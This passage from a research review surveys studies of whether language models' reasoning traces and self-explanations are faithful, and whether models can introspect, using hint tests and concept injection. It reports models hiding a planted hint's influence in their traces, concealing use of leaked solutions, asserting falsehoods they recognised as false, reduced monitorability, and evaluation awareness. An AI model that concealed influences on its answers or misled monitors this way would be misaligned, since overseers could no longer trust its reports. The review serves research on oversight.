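Suppose the user's remark leads a model to answer Saturn in 100 runs, and 10 of the traces mention the remark. Then faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 84% for the same model. The higher figure means that someone who collected 16 traces would probably find at least one that mentioned the remark, but a user normally sees only one trace.

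Zaman and Srivastava give two replies to the objection that their measure picks out a few lucky runs, and neither works. The first is that a steady rise fits incomplete reporting but not random acknowledgement. But the measure can never fall as $k$ increases, and it rises whenever some but not all of the traces mention the hint, whatever the reason. The second is that random acknowledgement would produce similar growth for every hint. But different base rates are enough to make one curve steep and another flat. For example, a model that mentioned metadata in one run out of 1,000 would reach only about 1.6% at $k = 16$.

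A flat curve is still informative because it means most questions produced no acknowledgement of the hint even after many attempts. That is hard to explain by a lack of space in any one trace. The paper's abstract attributes much of the failure to mention hints to tight token limits, but the experiment collected more traces, not longer ones, so it did not test that explanation.

The judge that decided whether a trace mentioned the hint was also unreliable. When Zaman and Srivastava compared it with their own labels, only 36% of the traces it accepted mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of those that did. Repeated sampling magnifies false alarms, so a judge that wrongly accepted 5% of traces without a mention would give a model that never mentions the hint a faithful@16 of about 56%. The researchers repeated the dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words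 and got the same results, but that check does not address faithful@$k$.

### Influence that passes through a silent trace

The strongest part of the reply to the hint studies comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which splits the effect of a hint into two routes. Let $c_0$ be the trace the model writes without the hint and $c_h$ the one it writes with it, and let $p$ be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

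$$\text{direct effect} = p(\text{hint}, c_0) - p(\text{no hint}, c_0)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(\text{no hint}, c_h) - p(\text{no hint}, c_0)$$

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint but makes the model answer from the trace it wrote without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter removes the hint but supplies the trace the model wrote when the hint was present. Jia and colleagues treat the unmentioned hint as a typical shortcut from the prompt to the answer. The direct effect corresponds to this shortcut, which their completeness formula is meant to detect.

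Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's influence on the answer passes through the trace, even when the trace doesn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, this indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black-squares hint. They conclude that traces that don't mention the hint are not purely after-the-fact justifications.

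That is right in the sense that the text helped to produce the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that text. Suppose the model gives Saturn a probability of 3% after a trace about rotation periods. Adding the user's remark raises this to 10%. Replacing the trace with the flattening argument, without adding the remark, raises it from 3% to 70%. Nearly all of the effect then passes through the argument. But the remark may still be why the model looked for that argument, so a rationalisation can have an indirect effect too.

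For Qwen3-32B with metadata hints, the indirect effect was negative, meaning that, on average, the traces it wrote with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely when the model answered without the hint. If the traces weighed against the answer the model went on to give, "incomplete" seems too mild a description of them.

The distinction between omission and falsehood still matters. The flattening trace is incomplete, but it would be false if it added "I reached this purely from the physics" when the remark had decided the matter. Researchers usually score the hint test in a way that puts both in the same category, so it doesn't show how common each one is.

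Planted hints may also be an unusually hard test of whether traces are faithful, because a model can copy a professor's answer without writing any steps. Du and colleagues cite work by Emmons and others suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A low acknowledgement rate for simple hints is therefore weak evidence that a model could hide a long calculation.

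### What developers reported in late 2026

Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, test faithfulness differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, includes a score for "unfaithful thinking", defined as anything in the trace that would be an important surprise to someone who had seen only the model's output. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The score is based on comparing the trace with the output, so a model that followed a user's hint without mentioning it in either would score well.

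One of Anthropic's honesty tests is closer to a planted hint. Models received coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, for instance in a newer release of the same package. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. This figure is based on the final message, so the model may well have mentioned the leak in its trace.

In another test, system prompts asked the model to assert things it had elsewhere said were false, such as that the moon landing was faked. Mythos 5.1 sometimes complied even though it recognised in its trace that the claim was false. Here too, a person reading only the answer would miss this. The trace can also be misleading. When Anthropic examined activations from transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, some suggested that the model had decided on a harmful action before it wrote a long deliberation about whether to take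 it. These examples came mostly from an early version of the model, and they do not show how often this happens in normal use.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra model card as describing a "substantial decrease", compared with earlier models, in how much a monitor can learn from the model's traces. OpenAI adds that its evidence that such models could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told them to do so. A model that can omit something from its trace when told to will not necessarily omit it otherwise, and a hint experiment tests what the model does without that instruction.

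Newer models may also recognise that a hint experiment is a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, readings of the model's activations linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, it is unclear how this awareness changes behaviour. A note offering a stolen answer key looks very much like a test, and a model that suspects one might take more care to mention the note than to mention a user's passing remark.

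## Asking the model afterwards why it answered

When a user asks a model why it chose Saturn, the model starts a new computation. It may reuse part of the original computation through the stored activations, or it may infer a likely reason from the visible words alone. It can produce the same sentence about flattening either way.

### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic mapped how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 when it has to answer in one word. They found two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the sum by combining "near 36" with "near 60", which gives roughly 92. The other handles only the last digits, using what amounts to a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, which is the number near 92 that ends in 5.

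The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers mapped the computation that produced 95 in this longer conversation and found the same two pathways as before.

The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But it leaves out the estimate and adds a carrying step that the researchers did not find. Nobody could spot the error by reading the explanation, because its arithmetic is correct. The explanation would also fail Nisbett and Wilson's test of self-knowledge, because an outsider asked how someone added 36 and 59 would guess the same method.

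The researchers suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever internal arrangement produces the right sums. Nothing in training forces the model's explanation to match how it calculates.

This is a single example, and such maps capture only part of a computation. But the researchers confirmed in another case that the last-digit table affects the model's output. The model also used the table to predict the year in a journal citation, and when the researchers replaced the entry for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

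An explanation can sound like insight into a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then revealed the ages and asked what had led to each choice. One model named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six in the basic version of the task. Once a model has been given the correct ages, it can infer that formal writing might suggest an adult without any access to its earlier reasoning. Three texts are too few to show how common this is.

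### An expert's opinion that explanations rarely mention

In the addition case, the researchers compared an explanation with a map of the computation. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked whether the computation that writes an explanation uses the actual cause of the answer. Eftekharizadeh planted a known cause by starting each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that a domain expert had settled on a particular wrong option.

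| Model | Rise in the hinted answer | Explanations that cited the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | At most 1.8% |

Eftekharizadeh tested Llama-3.2-1B after the other three, and the hint had much less influence on it.

Every prompt contained the hinted answer, followed by "Why did you choose (X)? Because", so that the answer stayed constant while the explanation was examined. A model that had not followed the hint therefore had to explain an answer it had not given, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments explained choosing a photograph they had not picked. These cases account for most of Qwen3-8B's higher rate. It mentioned the expert in 16.7% of them, compared with 3.1% of cases in which it had followed the hint.

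The explanations had a 48-token limit, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often. Eftekharizadeh searched all 8,464 explanations for mentions the automatic detector had missed and found eight. In seven of them, the limit had cut the sentence off just before the word for the expert.

When an explanation leaves out the expert, the model may have written it without using the hint, or the hint may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it. Reading more explanations can't distinguish between these possibilities, so Eftekharizadeh examined the model's activations.

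### Three kinds of internal evidence

Researchers often take certain internal measurements as signs that a model uses a piece of information. Eftekharizadeh argues that each measurement can give a positive result for reasons unrelated to that information, so each needs its own control. A good control repeats the procedure as closely as possible but removes the information about which option the expert named in the hint.

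Researchers can disable or replace parts of the network one at a time to see whether a few of them carry most of the hint's effect, but parts needed for writing any fluent sentence will also score highly. To account for this, Eftekharizadeh compared the top-scoring parts with random sets of the same type from the same layers. On one group of questions, the top set had 2.42 times the effect of the random set. On a separate group, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the study's threshold of 2.0. In an earlier trial with a different hint, 24 of 476 parts recovered 91% of the hint's effect on the answer itself, so the method can detect a large influence.

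To test whether the explanation depends on activations from the moment of the answer, researchers copied those activations into it. This changed the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale, but activations from a run in which the expert named a different option changed it by 0.189. Inserting foreign activations therefore disturbed the explanation by about the same amount whichever hint they came from. After a further correction for prompt length, the difference between the two hints was indistinguishable from zero.

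Eftekharizadeh also fitted directions in the activations that represent which option the expert named. In the first three models, these accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation on questions left out of the fitting. Eftekharizadeh then edited the activations at the point where the model gives its answer, either erasing the component along the fitted direction or replacing it with the value it would have had under a different hint. The study measured how far each edit moved the probabilities for the explanation's next word, on a scale where 1 is the effect of rewriting the hint itself.

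This last test had two controls. One was a random direction with the same statistical spread as the model's ordinary activations. For the other, Eftekharizadeh ran the same fitting procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which option the expert had named. If $\theta$ is the effect of the real direction and $\theta_0$ that of a control, the share that the control reproduces is

$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

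To pass, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $R$ had to be below 0.5.

Llama-3.2-3B showed the largest effect. Erasing the direction moved the probabilities by 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of rewriting the hint. This was more than the random direction moved them in all three repetitions, so the result would have looked like a success if that had been the only control. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The edits were about the same size, so a larger change to the activations does not explain this. Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect, and Qwen3-8B showed a negligible one.

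An effect of 0.28% would have been tiny even if it had passed. Its size is less surprising given that the edit changed only one position in one early layer and left the expert's sentence in the prompt, so the model still had access to it. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the hint was easiest to decode, and acknowledges that the model may use the hint elsewhere.

### One qualified pass

Llama-3.2-1B met the standard on one of the two edits. Replacing the hint's value moved the probabilities by 0.00047, and the effect was larger than that of either control in all three repetitions. Erasing the value had no clear effect, although an earlier round on other questions had suggested one.

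The pass is hard to interpret because the edits differed in size. The replacement along the real direction was about three times as large as the one along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as the one along the random direction. A larger edit could have a larger effect regardless of what it represented.

Another problem affects every model in the study. Suppose the model has to explain the answer Saturn. Changing the expert's hint from Saturn to Neptune changes both the planet named and whether the expert agrees with the answer, so the explanation might change only because of the disagreement.

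Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal access remains unresolved. A failed control means only that one kind of edit, in one place, did not establish that the explanation uses the hint. The model could still use the hint through other components, through several positions at once or in a form that a single direction does not capture. The study therefore does not prove that models make up their explanations. Its firmer result is that the evidence from each of the three methods looked encouraging but failed its control in the three main models.

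### Reporting preferences learned from examples

More positive results come from experiments that give a model something new to report. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between condos that differed in five ways, such as floor space and ceiling height. The experiment had four steps:

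1. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute. The character preferred whichever option had the higher value of $\sum_i \omega_i o_i$, where $\omega_i$ is the weight for an attribute and $o_i$ is the option's score on it.
2. They trained the models on 50 choices per character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
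3. They gave the models new choices and worked out from the results which weights the models were actually using.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models couldn't infer the weights from common sense. They also couldn't infer them by rereading their choices, because no conversation contained both a choice and a report. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

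| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented preferences, guesses by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Invented preferences, reports after learning them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Invented preferences, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

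The researchers gave the models practice by showing them correct reports for half the characters, then tested them on the other half. The improvement carried over to 100 new characters for whom the models had received no preference training. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of from a similar test on people is about 0.80.

The results for invented preferences are good evidence that the models could report something never stated in their training. Plunkett and colleagues avoid calling this introspection. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also teach it to say that it prefers them, without the model consulting the process behind any choice. The results for existing preferences are weaker evidence, because common sense probably shapes both how a model chooses a cereal and how it says it chooses one.

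These reports were also about lasting preferences. A person may know that they generally care about price and still be wrong about why they bought a particular coat. Likewise, a model that can describe how it usually weighs different factors may not know whether the user's remark led it to answer Saturn in a particular conversation.

### A model against an outsider

If a model has *privileged access* to its own states, it should explain itself better than another model trained on the same data can explain it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on three tasks in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Some models learned to describe what kind of text activates a given direction in a target model. Others learned to predict what the target would answer if researchers replaced some of its activations or removed a hint from the question.

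The table shows how often explainers gave a fully correct prediction about Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but removing it actually changed the answer in about half. Training greatly improved the predictions, especially when the explainer and the target were the same model.

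Some of that advantage may come from a shared internal format. To describe a direction, an explainer receives the target's activations as input, and a different model first has to translate them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing its own directions, and two closely related models did about as well. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 on the same target, but 74.1 after the researchers trained a layer to translate between the two models.

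Format cannot explain the gap on the hint task, because the explainer sees only text there. A model could work out what it would answer without the hint and compare that with the answer it gave, without remembering anything about the original decision. Ericsson and Simon objected that people cannot recall a comparison they never made, but a model can sometimes make the comparison when asked. An outside model would find this harder because it would have to predict another model's answer.

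The advantage disappeared with more varied questions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function that picks random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, evidently because the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30.

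Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved greatly, roughly matching Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about the other, they predicted each other's behaviour as accurately as their own, so the study found no evidence that the models had privileged access to their own behaviour.

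*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself, and suggests that general ability matters at least as much. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a study by Song and colleagues in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'.

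The conflict may arise because hint questions have only a few possible answers. A model can perhaps work out silently whether it would have chosen B, but not whether a long piece of writing would have contained a particular error. If so, Li and colleagues' result would hold, but only for a narrow set of questions.

Predicting the effect of an edit is also easier than explaining a behaviour, because the question already includes the suspected cause. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to write open-ended explanations. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answer to a planted hint rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On more varied behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak models predict what the explaining model would do but misled strong models with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

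### Do answers and explanations share a computation?

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found more direct signs that a trained model's explanations can draw on the same computation as its answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of correct statements about how its answers would change without a hint, while penalising any change in the answers. The answers drifted anyway, so some of the statements became out of date. On unseen hint questions where the old and new behaviour called for different statements, the model's statement matched its current behaviour 79% of the time.

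They then took pairs of questions with the same hint and copied activations from one to the other, at many layers and positions. Copies that strongly affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. In a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations did not change to match its behaviour, the correlation was 0.53.

The contrast between the two models suggests that training can tie explanations more closely to behaviour. But the copied activations carried more than the hint's influence, and the comparison lacked the kind of scrambled control Eftekharizadeh recommends. The explanations were again predictions about what would happen if a hint were removed. If the model makes such a prediction by answering the question a second time, we would expect the same parts of the network to matter for both the original answer and the prediction.

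### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Models can also give useful explanations without special training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain each judgment. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, once with its explanation and once without. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

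$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% has a gain of 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Their explanations were also more useful than those written by other models that had given the same answer, including stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations.

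Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the groups, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

Mayne and colleagues take the advantage of a model's own explanations over other models' explanations as a sign of privileged access. They may be right, but a model's general beliefs could produce the same advantage. A model that treats age as important in heart disease will tend to give age weight when it judges a patient and to mention age when it explains the judgment. Its explanation would then help someone predict its next answer, even if the model had no access to the computation behind its previous answer. The order of answer and explanation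 also varied at random, so many of the explanations came before the answer and may have influenced it.

To rule out the possibility that a model's report is based on general beliefs, researchers need to ask about a state the model could not have inferred from those beliefs or from the conversation. They can, for example, create such a state by changing the model's activations, then ask it to report any change.

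## Altering a model's internal state and asking what it notices

Researchers can usually check a model's account of itself only against its behaviour, because they don't know what its internal state was. In *concept injection*, they add a pattern that represents a concept, such as bread, directly to the model's activations and ask whether the model notices anything. They can then check its answer against the change they made, which the model can't discover by rereading the conversation.

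### How to inject a concept

Lindsey describes a simple way to make such a pattern, called a *concept vector*, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make and use one for Saturn, an experimenter would:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about Saturn" and record its activations at one layer, just before it replies.
2. Do the same for 100 other words and average the results.
3. Subtract the average from the Saturn activations, which leaves mostly what is specific to Saturn.
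4. Start a new conversation and add the result to the activations at the same layer, from a chosen token onwards.

If $h(c)$ is the recording for concept $c$, $\bar{h}$ is the average and $h_t$ is the activations at token $t$, then

$$v_c = h(c) - \bar{h}, \qquad h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha v_c$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. A weak injection may have no visible effect, while a very strong one makes the model talk only about the injected concept or write garbled text.

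The experimenter chose the concept and can run the same conversation without it, so a correct report is hard to attribute to luck or common sense. But the experimenter can't be entirely certain what the model was given, because Lindsey acknowledges that a vector may carry other meanings for the model besides the intended one.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria:

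- *Accuracy:* the description is true.
- *Grounding:* a different state would have led to a different description.
- *Internality:* the state affects the description through the model's internal processing, and not through text the model has already written. A model that keeps mentioning bread could read its own last few sentences and conclude that it is preoccupied with bread, but so could anyone else.
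- *Metacognitive representation:* the model internally registers something about the state, and does not merely turn the state into words.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose an injection makes a model more likely to say "love", and someone asks the model what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then produce "love" only because the injection made that word likely. The sentence would be accurate and grounded even though the model had not recognised anything.

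Lindsey asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Injecting a vector for "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model say "yes". To answer correctly, the model seems to need some internal sign that the concept is out of place. This is indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, which Lindsey does not claim to have demonstrated.

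### What Claude Opus 4.1 detected

In the main experiment, the prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. A reply succeeded only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and correctly identified that concept.

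Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It and Claude Opus 4 did best of the models tested, which all date from 2025 or earlier. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injection in 100 control trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

Injecting anything into a model might make it more inclined to say "yes". Lindsey tested this with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" more often under injection. Other models need the same check, because *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections into the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B pushed its answers to unrelated questions towards "yes".

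Opus 4.1 usually failed, and in different ways. After an "ocean" injection, it denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With injections in later layers, it sometimes denied detecting anything, then used the injected word by accident and corrected itself. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the concept.

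These figures make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose a model reports 20% of injections and never gives a false alarm, and half of all trials include an injection. A "yes" then means there was an injection, but after a "no" there is still a 44% chance that there was one. A "no" from the model is therefore about as ambiguous as a sleeper's report of no dream.

Even a successful report may be partly invented. Opus 4.1 described one injected pattern, taken from text in capital letters, as "overly intense", and in other trials it claimed to have emotional reactions. The experiment can verify only that the model detected an injection and named the right concept. Lindsey suspects that the prompt encouraged some of the other details. As with a dream report given right after waking, the gist is more trustworthy than the details.

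### A word the model did not choose

In another experiment, Lindsey asks the model about something it has already said, which is closer to asking for an explanation after an answer. The experimenter gives the model a sentence and asks what word comes to mind, but also writes the model's reply, for example "bread" after a sentence unrelated to bread. The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically reply that it was an accident.

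Lindsey then repeated the exchange while injecting the bread vector into the activations at the original sentence, before the reply. Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often and sometimes claimed that it had meant to say it. The experiment used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, with three checks:

- Injecting an unrelated concept showed whether any disturbance would have the same effect.
- Injecting the matching concept only after the reply did not have a similar effect, so the timing mattered.
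- Asking the model to copy the sentence showed whether the injection had simply changed what it read.

The model's judgement therefore depended partly on activations from before the reply. This is good evidence that a retrospective report can draw on the moment it describes, although here the altered record made the report false. The model accepted a word the experimenter had written and made up a reason the word had come to mind, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments did.

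In a follow-up, *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) report clearer numbers for a different model, Llama-3.1-70B. They gave it open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", but wrote the first few words of its answer themselves, such as "Haggis is". The model completed the answer and then judged whether someone else had written the beginning. On the five topics where it reliably flagged short openings as suspicious, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

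The researchers then replaced the stored activations of the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, leaving the visible conversation unchanged. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. The researchers also produced the opposite error. When the model had freely chosen a topic, swapping in activations from a request about a different topic led it to disown its answer. This worked on all eight topics they tried, provided they made the swap at the right point.

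The swap worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to have used the stored activations when it judged, rather than a verdict it had reached while writing. A person reporting a dream in the morning has no such record to consult.

But these activations belong to the user's request, so after the swap the model may behave as if the user had asked for haggis. It might then be checking whether the answer fits the request rather than whether it had planned to give it. Lindsey's copying check guards against a similar problem in the earlier experiment.

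Models can also recognise planted text by its unfamiliar style, which an outsider could notice too. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 disowned planted text that went against its preferences in 9 to 35% of cases, with no false alarms, but that such judgements depended mainly on style.

In the planet example, if an experimenter had written the answer "Neptune" for a model, the model might be able to detect that it had not been about to give that answer. It could do so without detecting that the user's remark had made it favour Saturn.

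### Injections made earlier in the conversation

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continues while the model answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the injection before asking the question, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B hardly ever answered "yes" unless the prompt included a document that described how such introspection might work and contained the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

The researchers tested 24 prompts, which combined four descriptions of the change with six choices of background text. They scored each prompt by averaging its accuracy on trials with and without an injection, so guessing would give 50%. The original question scored 50.1% without a document and about 70% with the one on introspection. A vaguer question, which asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, scored 68% without a document and 84% after meaningless filler text. An explanation of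 the mechanism helped with some questions, but the model could do well without one.

Another version wrongly told the model that the researchers had changed its weights. Accuracy was similar, so the model apparently could not tell how they had altered it. The document's effect varied between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, it reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

Some of the rise in "yes" answers may reflect general uncertainty. Injections hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions, but they changed the answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Answers to the injection question changed by up to 39.1 points, but with several prompts they changed less than the answers to the confusing questions.

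Evidence that the model could identify the concept is harder to explain in this way. The researchers gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and measured how much its choice $Y$ revealed about the injected concept $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

This is zero if the choice reveals nothing about the concept, and $\log_2 9$ (about 3.17 bits) if the choice always identifies it. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model picked out "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never picked out "cats" or "bread".

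These choices came from a logit-lens reading at layer 62 of 64, not from the model's final output. After an injection, a similar reading of the yes-or-no question showed the probability of "yes" approaching 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropping sharply in the last few layers. The model could thus answer "no" even though its activations contained a clear sign of the injection. An experimenter who looked only at its answers would have missed most of this evidence.

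### What happens inside the model

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers an explanation for some of these denials. It studied Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts and used an approximation of parts of the network to identify *features*, which are recurring patterns in its activations. Some features, called *gates*, promote the answer "No" by default. Hundreds of thousands of others, called *evidence carriers*, each respond weakly to certain kinds of injection. Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to report that it has detected something.

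To test this, the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to the activity they had without an injection. The model's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers copied the gates' activity from injected trials into uninjected ones, the model falsely reported injections up to 25.1% of the time. The gates account for some of the effect, but not all of it.

The gates had much less influence on naming the concept. When the researchers started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and left it to name the concept, restoring the gates reduced correct answers only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting an injection and naming the injected concept seem to rely on largely separate mechanisms.

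Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something had happened even when they could not reliably say what. This resembles a white dream, in which a sleeper remembers dreaming but not the content. However, the sleeper admits to having lost the content, whereas the models tended to make up common, concrete concepts.

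The ability to detect injections appears to come from later training. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. The researchers tested another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, at each stage of training. It first detected injections reliably after learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training it only to imitate good answers did not produce reliable detection.

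Later training may also teach models to deny having internal states. When the researchers removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A separate vector they trained to improve these reports raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false alarms. The usual detection rates therefore probably underestimate what the model can detect.

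In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions in a text. They asked three smaller models to name the position or answer "none", rather than answer yes or no. On average, the models chose the right position 44 to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When no concept had been injected, they correctly answered "none" 63 to 89% of the time. Zou and colleagues used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for concepts in general.

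They also found that attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another) in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change, while one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it named. When the researchers made those later heads attend to a different position, the models tended to name that position instead.

### Privileged access

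Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that evidence of introspection has to meet two conditions. The first is *privileged access*, which means that the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, which a person can feel but others can only infer from signs such as behaviour.

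Concept injection meets this condition by design because the text is the same with and without the injection. The prefilled-word test and the experiments on earlier injections meet it for the same reason.

Singh and colleagues found that another kind of experiment does not meet the condition. In one example, researchers gave a model sentences about everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby "I love you" or "I hate you". They labelled each sentence according to the model's activations, and the model had to predict the labels of new sentences. It did well, but the labels also followed the meaning of the sentences, so the model could learn the pattern from the text without access to its activations.

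To check this, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the initial representations of the input words, before the model had processed them in context. For labels based on the main patterns of variation in the activations, these classifiers did at least as well as the model. In a test based on whether sentences described wrongdoing, the researchers shuffled the original labels before deriving new ones from the activations. The new labels still came from the model's activations but no longer matched the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

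The random preferences that Plunkett and colleagues taught their models are a better case, because nothing in the questions gave them away.

### Second-order computation

The second condition is *second-order computation*. The report must come from a representation about another internal state, such as "my normal representation has changed". It is not enough for the report to depend on the model's activations, because everything a model does depends on them. That includes tasks nobody would call introspection, such as classifying a film review as positive.

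Singh and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect injections accurately without representing anything about the model's thoughts, so counting correct reports cannot distinguish it from a system that monitors itself.

They therefore looked for a case where a model that detects anything unusual would answer differently from one that detects injections specifically. In their *gaslight* condition, they did not change the activations but added a line to the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only choices were an injection or no injection, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an injection on ordinary trials but often reported one on gaslight trials.

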